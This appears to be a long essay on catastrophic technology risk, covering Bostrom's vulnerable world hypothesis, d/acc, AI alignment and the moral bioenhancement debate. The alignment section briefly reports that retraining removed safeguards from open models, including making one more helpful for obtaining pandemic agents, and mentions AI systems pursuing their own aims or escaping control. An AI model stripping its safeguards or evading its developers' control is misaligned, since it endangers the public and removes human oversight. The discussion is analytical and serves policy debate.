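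Nobody knows whether an equivalent of easy nuclear weapons exists, and Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. One argument for such confidence is that nature would have stumbled on any easy route to catastrophe during billions of years. Nielsen replies that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while scientists use their understanding to search in the right places. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, but an intense spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight, because magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide. They would discover this only by learning the chemistry. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. His example makes it plausible that such a danger could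 stay hidden for a long time, but it is not evidence that Earth has one.

### Dangers that nobody foresees

Unlike easy nuclear weapons, some technologies might cause disaster even if nobody wanted to do harm. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the first test, in 1945, did not ignite it. In 1954 American scientists badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test named Castle Bravo. They expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

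Bostrom asks readers to imagine that the mistake had been in the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This comes close to what he calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation because it carries a great hidden risk. In a true Type-0 case, the key actors would proceed even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1 percent chance of ignition and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have liked to wait but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. An enforceable agreement could have prevented that disaster, so it would not count as Type-0.

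His cleaner example is a particle-physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" until it has destroyed the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain an error, as the one for Castle Bravo did. Suppose a calculation puts the chance at one in a billion. If one such calculation in ten thousand is seriously wrong, and the true chance in those cases averages one in a hundred, the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

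Kinder physicists would still run this experiment, since nobody involved means any harm. A treaty would not stop it, because every government would have agreed to the experiment. Caution could still delay it, for example through a rule that independent teams must check the calculation first. Bostrom grants that a more careful actor could help in a Type-0 case, as long as less careful ones do not soon follow with the same technology. But if reviewers do not know which experiment is dangerous, they can only forbid all of them or allow the fatal one.

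Historical accidents seldom meet Bostrom's condition. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) cites asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as well-intentioned inventions that harmed millions. He adds that critics at the time had little influence because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute. Where someone had given a warning, part of the problem was that companies and governments lacked a reason to listen.

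### The dispute over shields

If some dangers come from missing knowledge, research might remove them. Joy thought this hopeless for the technologies he feared, partly because of the record of missile defence. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. Clarke thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but he called a national umbrella "nonsense". If 3 percent of 5,000 warheads get through, 150 explode. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but expected the same technology to produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy applied both points to Drexler's shield of nanomachines and to shields in general.

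The comparison with missiles is misleading for contagious disease, because an infection that gets past the defences must keep spreading to cause an epidemic, while a single warhead can destroy its target. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, measures that prevent more than two thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink, so an imperfect defence may be enough. The self-replication that worried Joy so much also gives defenders many chances to interrupt the spread, though they have fewer if attackers release the germ in many cities at once or if it spreads widely before anyone notices.

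Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that college laboratories would soon be able to create deadly pathogens, but rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He also thought that nobody could separate the good parts of technology from the bad, and quoted Kaczynski in support. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, with nanotechnology researchers giving up machines that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also adopt the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the server's operators can stop unwanted copying. Kurzweil conceded that this cannot work for living things, which carry their own instructions in DNA. This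 exception is important because he expected engineered pathogens well before self-replicating machines.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed defences, and Kurzweil put the damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers. He gave no source for the figure. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to replicators that did. Programmers can learn from early failures because they can study a new virus after it has struck and restore lost files from copies. The response to a lethal replicator would also have to be fast, since the deaths it caused in the meantime could not be reversed.

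The philosopher Max More took a harder line in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such great medical and military value. In his view, if only responsible developers stopped, they would disarm themselves, and reckless ones would ignore even fine-grained rules. He therefore wanted open societies to move faster than everyone else and to work on defences against nanotechnology and quicker ways to decode and disable engineered pathogens.

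Both replies assume that whoever leads in knowledge will also lead in defence. Kurzweil made this explicit in Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), where he predicted that defensive technologies would "grow along with the dangers". In the same passage he called the situation a race, which means that defenders could lose. The leading laboratory may also have an accident or leak the design, which was Joy's worry about the side effects of shields. How serious this risk is depends on the defence. An air filter works against many germs and reveals little to an attacker, whereas testing a vaccine against a pathogen that does not yet exist may require making the pathogen.

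### Who would choose the protective path?

If the order of inventions matters, people can try to influence it by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom first stated this principle, called differential technological development, in 2002. He argues that it makes sense even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because the time between a weapon and the protection against it still matters. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and its antidote in fifteen, and each year between the two carries a 2 percent risk of disaster. The total risk is almost 10 percent. Delaying the weapon by two years and speeding up the antidote by three would remove that risk.

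It seems obvious to Bostrom that physicists should not work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and that funders should support the monitoring of disease outbreaks. Other choices are harder. Machines that synthesise DNA, for example, are useful to both doctors and attackers. Better timing also gives no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence no matter how far technology advances.

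He addresses this advice to anyone in research, business or government "who cares altruistically about long-term outcomes", so a strategy about technology begins with the moral concern and foresight of individuals. Sometimes they have enough of both. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of the mirror images of ordinary molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could cause mass extinctions. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. Their field was small and driven by curiosity, and they had no product on the market, so they had much less to lose than a company with a profitable product would have had.

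Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in late 2023 because he wanted a strategy that would depend less on who is in charge. It means speeding up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. Fortune (2023) described his essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, an update one year later, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters already slow the virus and pocket devices detect it. The epidemic dies out within two months, even though only 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay at home when their device tells them to.

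Such tools need funding before they can protect anyone. An open vaccine design benefits everybody, but its developer cannot charge most of them, so each can leave the cost to others. Buterin therefore works on ways to fund public goods. In his "deep funding" scheme, human jurors compare a small sample of projects two at a time, and competing AI models extend those judgements to the rest. Donors or governments would still have to supply the money.

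The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences, and somebody must also slow the dangerous work. In reply, he proposed making those who develop, offer or use AI systems legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over. Hospitals and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their computers, much as the insurance premiums Joy proposed would have given companies a reason to choose safer research.

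If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. He calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

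With these additions, d/acc relies heavily on institutions. Courts would have to enforce liability, and governments would have to agree on who holds the signing keys and require manufacturers to install the chip locks. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety laws. The locks would make exemptions difficult once installed, but the military powers would have to accept them first.

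Nielsen made a related criticism of Bostrom and Buterin, that neither had shown how to make markets reward protective technology. He calls the danger "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and almost ungovernable instructions for causing a worldwide catastrophe. In his 2026 essay, he explains why markets supply some kinds of safety and not others. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years, because crashes are visible and immediately cost airlines money. Markets do much worse when the harm appears decades later, as with cigarettes, or falls on outsiders, as with air pollution. Protection against a recipe for ruin has both problems. Nielsen has suggested a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax, which would leave the choice to legislators.

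Governments reduce the danger of fire by requiring safer materials and alarms; nobody tries to make matches that can't start fires. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Because fires are common, voters and insurers know what they are paying for. They have less motive to pay to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Nielsen expects that major AI disasters would radically change which policies seem realistic, and he wants people to have ideas ready by then.

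### AI alignment as missing knowledge

Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is a current example of incomplete protective knowledge. Developers already have methods that work well in everyday use. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Companies have commercial reasons to use such methods. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs, and Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged later developers to do better. At the end of 2026, developers can make models refuse most dangerous requests, but they cannot guarantee that a highly capable model will behave as intended in every situation, even if it does well in tests and everyday use.

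They also cannot ensure that a safeguard will survive once other people have the model. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model that can generate genetic sequences, on the genomes of roughly 128,000 organisms. The institute left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, so the model performs very poorly when users ask for a virus that infects humans. But the institute published the model and its training code, and its researchers warned that further training "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". Nielsen is nearly certain that users could remove the safeguard quickly. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retrained an open language model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

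More research could solve part of this problem, perhaps by finding safeguards that survive retraining. The rest depends on decisions about release, since nobody has to publish a model before such safeguards exist. The same distinction applies to AI systems that might pursue aims of their own. A careful developer may not know how to detect or prevent this, and only research can help. Another developer may know that its tests are inadequate and release the system anyway, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Better methods would help in that case only if the developer used them, and they would not help against an army that wanted a model without restrictions.

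Nielsen calls the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems an oxymoron, because the knowledge of viruses that lets a model design therapies also lets it design weapons, and someone will always want a version without safeguards. In his 2025 essay, he also argues that alignment makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even with a perfect alignment method, so the lack of one cannot be the main limit on safety.

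Nielsen's comparison of alignment with making matches safe is too pessimistic in one respect. Anyone can carry matches, but the most powerful models need data centres that few organisations own, and governments could control those data centres for as long as that remains true. Reliably aligned systems could also help build defences and refuse to develop dangerous technologies. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do great harm through ordinary machines and infrastructure, without any recipe for ruin. Nielsen takes loss of control seriously and agrees that technical alignment is part of the solution, but he thinks researchers have mistaken it for the whole.

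Missing knowledge also leaves a choice that easy misuse does not. If everyone knew how to make a bomb from glass and a battery, no government could undo the discovery. But a developer that cannot yet show that its next model is safe can wait for better methods. The state of alignment research therefore limits how soon people can have AI that is both very powerful and safe, but it does not force anyone to go ahead before then.

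## Whether human morality sets the limit

What people care about and how far ahead they look partly determine whether a developer waits for better safety methods or a government decides against a new weapon. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought older moral rules gave little help with such choices. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that ethics had dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because people's actions reached no further, but modern technology could ruin the lives of people not yet born. Jonas asked people to keep a genuinely human life possible in future, and to give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of benefit. He modelled this responsibility on a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who can offer nothing in return.

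Jonas believed that people could learn to feel this responsibility, partly by vividly imagining what might go wrong. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are less hopeful. In their book *Unfit for the Future* and an article of the same name (2012) that summarises it, they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups and responds weakly to strangers, large numbers of victims, the distant future and harm that comes from doing nothing. In their view, technology has made it much easier to do great harm than to do equal good. Democracies cannot make up for these weaknesses because voters share them, and moral education works too slowly. They conclude that scientists should look for means of moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic selection or other biomedical methods to make people morally better.

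Toby Ord, also a philosopher, takes a milder view in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six and attributes the danger to humanity's power outgrowing its wisdom. He compares humanity to an adolescent strong enough to get into serious trouble but lacking patience and foresight. Ord means the wisdom of humanity as a whole, which can grow through research, public debate and better institutions without changing anyone's brain. Persson and Savulescu are concerned with the maturity of individuals, particularly how strongly they are moved to help people they will never meet. As an example of misplaced priorities, Ord pointed out that the body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of about $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments could correct that with a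 modest payment.

### A morality for small groups

For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. According to Savulescu and Persson, evolution favoured people who felt bad about hurting members of their own group and who mistrusted outsiders. People also came to feel responsible mostly for what they caused themselves, and less so for what they let happen or contributed to along with many others.

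A driver who hits a pedestrian will probably feel terrible for years, while a biologist who publishes a method that could make a virus more dangerous may feel nothing, even though the expected harm could be far greater. The biologist's possible victims are strangers, the harm may never come, and somebody else would have to commit the crime. Savulescu and Persson's own example is climate change, in which billions of people each add emissions too small to detect.

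A trait that evolved is not necessarily hard to change. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* applies this point to the whole debate, arguing that what matters is whether people can change a disposition, rather than where it came from. Buchanan and Powell (2018) give the most detailed version of the objection in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders develops in much the same way, when people grow up with signs of danger that once came from other groups, such as infectious disease, competition for food and violence. In safe and prosperous conditions it tends to weaken, and moral concern can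 spread.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, governments can widen people's moral concern indirectly by preventing disease, enforcing the law and keeping the peace. They cite Britain's abolition of the slave trade, and later of slavery in its empire, as a change that went beyond talk, since it cost the country a good deal. But they also call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that can disappear if harsh conditions return or if propagandists persuade people that they have. This makes it hard to rely on, because a war or a pandemic would weaken moral concern just when dangerous weapons were most tempting.

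In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that responses to threat or scarcity, like the flea's armour, explain only some of the moral limits they have in mind. People care less about their own distant future than about next week, although their future selves do not threaten them. They favour relatives even in palaces, where nobody is short of food. Seeing one person suffer can arouse as much sympathy in them as seeing a crowd suffer. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) add that when hostility between two groups fades, each may merely find the other useful, and trade can flourish between people who would do nothing to help each other.

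This reply refutes the claim that good conditions would remove every bias. But a permanent bias need not be the main limit on safety. Most people think too little about old age, and a compulsory pension scheme makes them save anyway. Buchanan and Powell give similar examples, including laws that make people pay for injuries they cause and constitutions that restrain short-sighted majorities. Biases would be the main limit only if no workable rule could compensate for them.

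### Harm and benefit

Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than benefiting led to a long dispute with the philosopher John Harris. In their first paper, from 2008, they described a gunman who killed 32 people in a few minutes and said that it was almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris called this absurd in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). On 25 December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner and probably saved all 290 people on board. Giving polio vaccine on sugar lumps to 32 children in a queue also takes a few minutes. Handguns and vaccines both took a long time to develop, and both act quickly once they exist.

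Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that Schuringa could save the passengers only because somebody had put them in danger while he was sitting nearby. Most people will never have such a chance, but almost anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes a single card. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox and had to reach every country. Persson and Savulescu thought that a coordinated release of a modified virus in major airports could kill at least as many people as the programme saved, and much faster.

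Harris is right that protection can be quick and effective, but Persson and Savulescu make the stronger case about opportunity. Their examples also suggest that safeguards matter, a point they emphasize less. They observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives at work, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. Passengers do not have to rely on every pilot being unusually kind. The ease of doing harm therefore explains why modern life is dangerous, but it does not show whether better people or better safeguards would reduce the danger more.

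Harris also objected that wickedness may not be the most likely cause of disaster. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Kinder people can still make technical mistakes. Persson and Savulescu accepted this and said they had only called moral enhancement necessary, which leaves room for other dangers and remedies. But in 2008 they had also argued that it must reach practically everyone, since a very small number of malicious people would be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom raises a similar difficulty about changing people's preferences.

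### What voters will accept

Someone still has to pass the rules that make selfish people behave well. Savulescu and Persson expect democracies to fail at this because politicians who passed strict measures on climate change would lose their jobs. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, a result in probability about decisions by majority vote. If 10,001 voters decide independently and each has a 51 percent chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

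The calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently. People who follow the same news do not, so neither the comforting figure nor the alarming one applies directly to a real election. Savulescu and Persson's argument also requires voters to be wrong more often than right, which they infer from the biases rather than from a record of votes.

Buchanan and Powell argue that few people in the United States deny that they owe something to later generations. They think much of the resistance to climate policy there comes from false beliefs about the evidence, which many people hold, often because they distrust scientists. No drug is likely to change whom people trust as an expert. They also see climate change as a set of collective action problems between countries, which treaties can solve by giving each government a reason to cooperate. In laboratory games, the threat of punishment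 changes behaviour far more than oxytocin does, without changing people's motives.

Persson and Savulescu do not deny that punishment is powerful, but they argued in 2017 that most people in rich democracies would not vote for laws forcing them to make sacrifices for the poor in other countries or for future people. Possible agreements had been before the United Nations for decades. Only a few rich democracies had met the old target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

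Their own story of the commons weakens this answer somewhat. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each would lose by grazing fewer cattle while the others carried on. Savulescu and Persson conclude that the herdsmen need to trust each other. But an enforced limit on every herd would assure each herdsman that the others would comply, and even one who cared only about his own family would have good reason to vote for it. Altruism becomes essential when the people who would benefit cannot vote on the limit, such as foreigners and later generations, which is why climate change and world poverty suit Persson and Savulescu's argument so well. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would kill the voters themselves. Self-interest could lead them to support a law against such risks if they took the danger seriously, so a lack of foresight may be a bigger obstacle here than a lack of kindness.

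The British abolition of the slave trade is evidence on the harder kind of case, because the people it protected had no say in Parliament. It shows that a country can accept a loss for the sake of outsiders without first changing human biology. But abolition took decades of campaigning, and there may be less time than that to control a dangerous technology.

### Too little progress, or too slow?

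Savulescu and Persson say that people still lack the basic ethical skills they need to survive, about 2,500 years after Buddha, Confucius and Socrates taught. Buchanan and Powell strongly disagree. They see "monumental moral progress" in the rule of law, the abolition of slavery and the recognition of human rights. Because most of this progress came in the past 250 years, long after those teachers, Buchanan and Powell take the timing as evidence that teaching achieves little until institutions and living conditions support it.

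Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called moral progress slow only in comparison with technical progress. They argued that people can still learn about morality from Plato's Socrates, whereas the physics of his time is obsolete. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because early thinkers may have got more right about ethics than about physics, and the survival of their books is little evidence of how ordinary people behave. Persson and Savulescu are more convincing when they distinguish a society's official morality from its members' motives. European Union law recognises animals as sentient beings whose welfare deserves full regard, yet farms in the EU raise and kill them in enormous numbers. Civilised countries also committed genocide in the twentieth century.

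Both sides could accept much of the other's evidence. Persson and Savulescu quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. But they worry that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence might be catastrophic, so this progress could be real and still too slow. If moral teaching has been slow because it lacked institutional support, however, that is as good a reason to build institutions as to look for drugs.

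### What drugs have done so far

The case for moral bioenhancement needs evidence that a biomedical treatment can make people behave better. For some years the leading candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social attachment. In 2005 the economist Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave male students a nasal spray of oxytocin or placebo and had them play a game with real money. An investor received 12 units and could send any number of them to an anonymous trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo, and the average transfer was 17 percent higher. The spray might only have made people more willing to take risks, so the researchers ran a second experiment with the same risks but no human trustee. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive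 Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* reports that oxytocin made no difference in this control.

Trustees who took oxytocin did not give back more than those on placebo, so even the original result was about willingness to trust others, not trustworthiness. The difference matters for the safety of dangerous technology because a laboratory director who becomes more trusting may be easier to deceive.

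Later research did not support the finding. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* recounts that a 2015 review counted six studies that had failed to reproduce it. Kosfeld's senior co-author then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a much larger replication, registering the methods in advance so that the team could not adjust them to suit the results. The study had 677 participants and more than a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. In 2020 the team reported that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". An exploratory analysis suggested that the hormone might still make unusually distrustful people more trusting, but confirming this would require a new experiment.

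Another striking result on oxytocin and trust came from a test in which people handed over confidential answers in an envelope they could choose to seal. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) repeated the test twice in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* and ruled out a large effect, but not a small one. *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy*, a review of psychotherapy research, also describes the findings on trust and cooperation as mixed and dependent on the person and the setting.

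Where oxytocin does seem to increase trust, the effect may not extend to outsiders. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which the hormone raised people's trust in members of their own group but not in outsiders. Buchanan and Powell fear that any drug for altruism could have this flaw if, as many evolutionary theorists think, altruism and hostility to outsiders evolved together. Persson and Savulescu reply that even if neither trait could have evolved without the other, each may be able to persist alone. They accept that a drug would have to be combined with moral reasoning about why race or nationality should not count.

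In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues compared a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin, with a placebo and with another drug. Volunteers on citalopram were less likely to approve of harming one person to save several others when the harm was direct and personal. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where rejection leaves both players with nothing.

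Whether these changes are improvements depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five will welcome the first change. But Persson and Savulescu want to correct the habit of judging harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, and citalopram seems to have strengthened it. The second change makes people easier to live with but less willing to punish unfairness, and many informal rules depend on people who will punish it even when doing so leaves them worse off.

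Five years later, Crockett and colleagues had volunteers choose between money and mildly painful electric shocks, given either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. On placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The drug made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, but it did not increase their concern for the stranger relative to themselves. Both groups gave up roughly 1.2 or 1.3 times as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves. Nobody has shown that a dose taken in a laboratory would change how a person votes on a treaty or supervises a virus collection.

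Persson and Savulescu also count methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder, as a moral enhancer because it improves self-control and reduces impulsive violence. It is the best example of an existing drug that helps some people behave better. But a planned terrorist attack requires patience and self-control, so increasing them could help the attacker. Other researchers have turned to psychedelics, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about them. The experiments show that drugs can shift particular moral judgements and impulses, at least for a short time, but they do not yet offer a treatment for indifference to distant people or the distant future.

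### Danger and freedom

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that moral bioenhancement would be dangerous even if it worked. Ordinary moral judgement depends on a balance of several abilities, such as sympathy and a sense of fairness. A treatment that strengthened only one could upset the balance and lead to worse decisions. For example, a judge with greatly increased sympathy might be unable to sentence a violent offender who wept in court.

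Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, answered that a person can be unusually strong in one part of morality without judging worse overall. He also questioned why Agar favoured normal judgement. If Persson and Savulescu are right about its biases, normal judgement is already out of balance, so there is no presumption against changing it. Someone would still have to show that a particular treatment improves it, and the oxytocin studies suggest that this would be hard. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, published in *Bioethics*, argues that enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people while making others more dangerous.

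Harris's deeper worry was about freedom. He took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people must be "free to fall", because there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid. He also thought that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. He wanted more cognitive enhancement, which means improving people's ability to think and learn. The knowledge it produced could prevent many kinds of disaster, including asteroid strikes and natural epidemics.

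Persson and Savulescu replied that a drug that makes people do what they believe to be right would not take away their freedom. If freedom is compatible with causes that fully determine our actions, people who take the drug are as free as a naturally good person. If it instead requires that nothing fully determines our actions, no drug could work perfectly, so people would keep their freedom. On the point about reasoning, they argued that many people already know what they ought to do but fail to do it, as Harris himself had said, so better thinking does little for people whose motivation is weak.

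Persson and Savulescu's dilemma deals with free will but hardly addresses political freedom. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that the threat comes from the "enhancers", the people who would decide what counts as moral and apply the treatment to others. He also notes that, by the standards in use, alcohol and ecstasy could count as moral enhancers. The threat is serious because Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. A government with the power to alter its citizens' motives could easily mistake obedience for goodness. By 2017, Persson and Savulescu were defending only a "cautious" proposal, in which biomedical treatment would be one indispensable means among several.

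### Who would run the programme?

If people are too selfish and short-sighted to deal with climate change, the same failings may keep them from funding moral bioenhancement, choosing the right treatment and taking it. Andersson's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) makes this its main objection. Buchanan and Powell add that a worldwide programme would need agreement between governments, public consent and strong enforcement. Democracies, dictatorships and even terrorist groups would have to take part. A world that could organise all this could probably also manage the much smaller task of enforcing a treaty on biological weapons.

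Persson and Savulescu reply in *Biomedical moral enhancement* that people can want to act well in advance and then fail when the time comes. Someone who decides to fly less may know that a cheap holiday will be hard to resist, and might choose to take a drug now if it could strengthen their resolve. This reply is convincing for people with good intentions and weak wills. It does not cover people who want to cause harm, since they have no reason to take the drug. It also does not cover rival governments, each of which may fear that more scrupulous leaders would put it at a disadvantage.

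Persson and Savulescu admit that they see no satisfactory solution to the problem. They point out that it affects every kind of moral improvement, since flawed people also run the schools. It affects institutions too, because flawed people write the laws. But a law can work on people who do not want to be better. Buchanan and Powell can name laws that have done so, whereas no biomedical treatment has yet helped to solve a large social problem.

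### If the remedy fails

Persson and Savulescu do not promise that moral bioenhancement will arrive in time, or at all. They wrote in 2019 that it might well be necessary and that the most likely outcome might still be some disaster. Their account of human psychology could be largely correct even if no treatment works. In that case, the biases it describes would be a cause of danger that nobody can remove, like the physics of nuclear fission.

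Even if human morality could not change, it would not follow that it sets the limit on safety, and effort should go to whatever can still change. Ord's diagnosis is easier to act on because a society can become wiser by funding inspectors, recording near misses and giving someone the job of thinking about the next century.

Persson and Savulescu's list of biases would still be useful to those who write the rules. People feel less responsible when many contribute to a harm, so a law can make one named person answerable for each dangerous experiment. They discount losses far in the future, so insurance of the kind Joy proposed can make them pay this year for the risk of a later catastrophe. And because letting something happen feels less serious than causing it, a duty to report an unsafe laboratory may need to carry a penalty. It remains open whether people will adopt such rules before a disaster,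 and the same biases give reason for doubt. Adoption is hardest when today's voters would bear the burden and the benefit would go to strangers or to people not yet born.

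## Why better average character may not remove the danger

Suppose people overcame these biases, through education, better living conditions or moral bioenhancement, and the average person came to care much more about strangers and later generations. The gain in safety would depend on how many people could cause a disaster and why they might do it. Bostrom sorts technological dangers into types by these two factors and concludes that better motives would help greatly against some types and hardly at all against others.

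### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, which would almost certainly devastate a civilisation still in the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

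People who hope moral improvement will remove the danger want to change only one of the three features of that condition, the wide variety of human motives. They would leave weak policing and weak global governance as they are. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

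Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all possible future technologies. He suggests a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such destructive capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Bostrom's analysis of motives is useful whichever hypothesis is true, since it also applies to weapons that fall short of a black ball.

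### One person in a million

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the small group of people who would use it to cause mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely on its own. Bostrom expects this group to include people driven by ideological hatred, revenge, delusions or a wish to see what would happen. Punishment would not deter them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used such weapons.

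He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and a moral improvement that halved that number would leave 4,000. If a single success can kill billions, that improvement does almost nothing to reduce the danger. The share would have to fall to about one in twelve billion for there to be an even chance that no such person is alive.

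Other technologies would require more people to cause a catastrophe. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, for example, hundreds of people might each have to destroy a city. Nobody knows in advance how many people it would take, so Bostrom spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes a number between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

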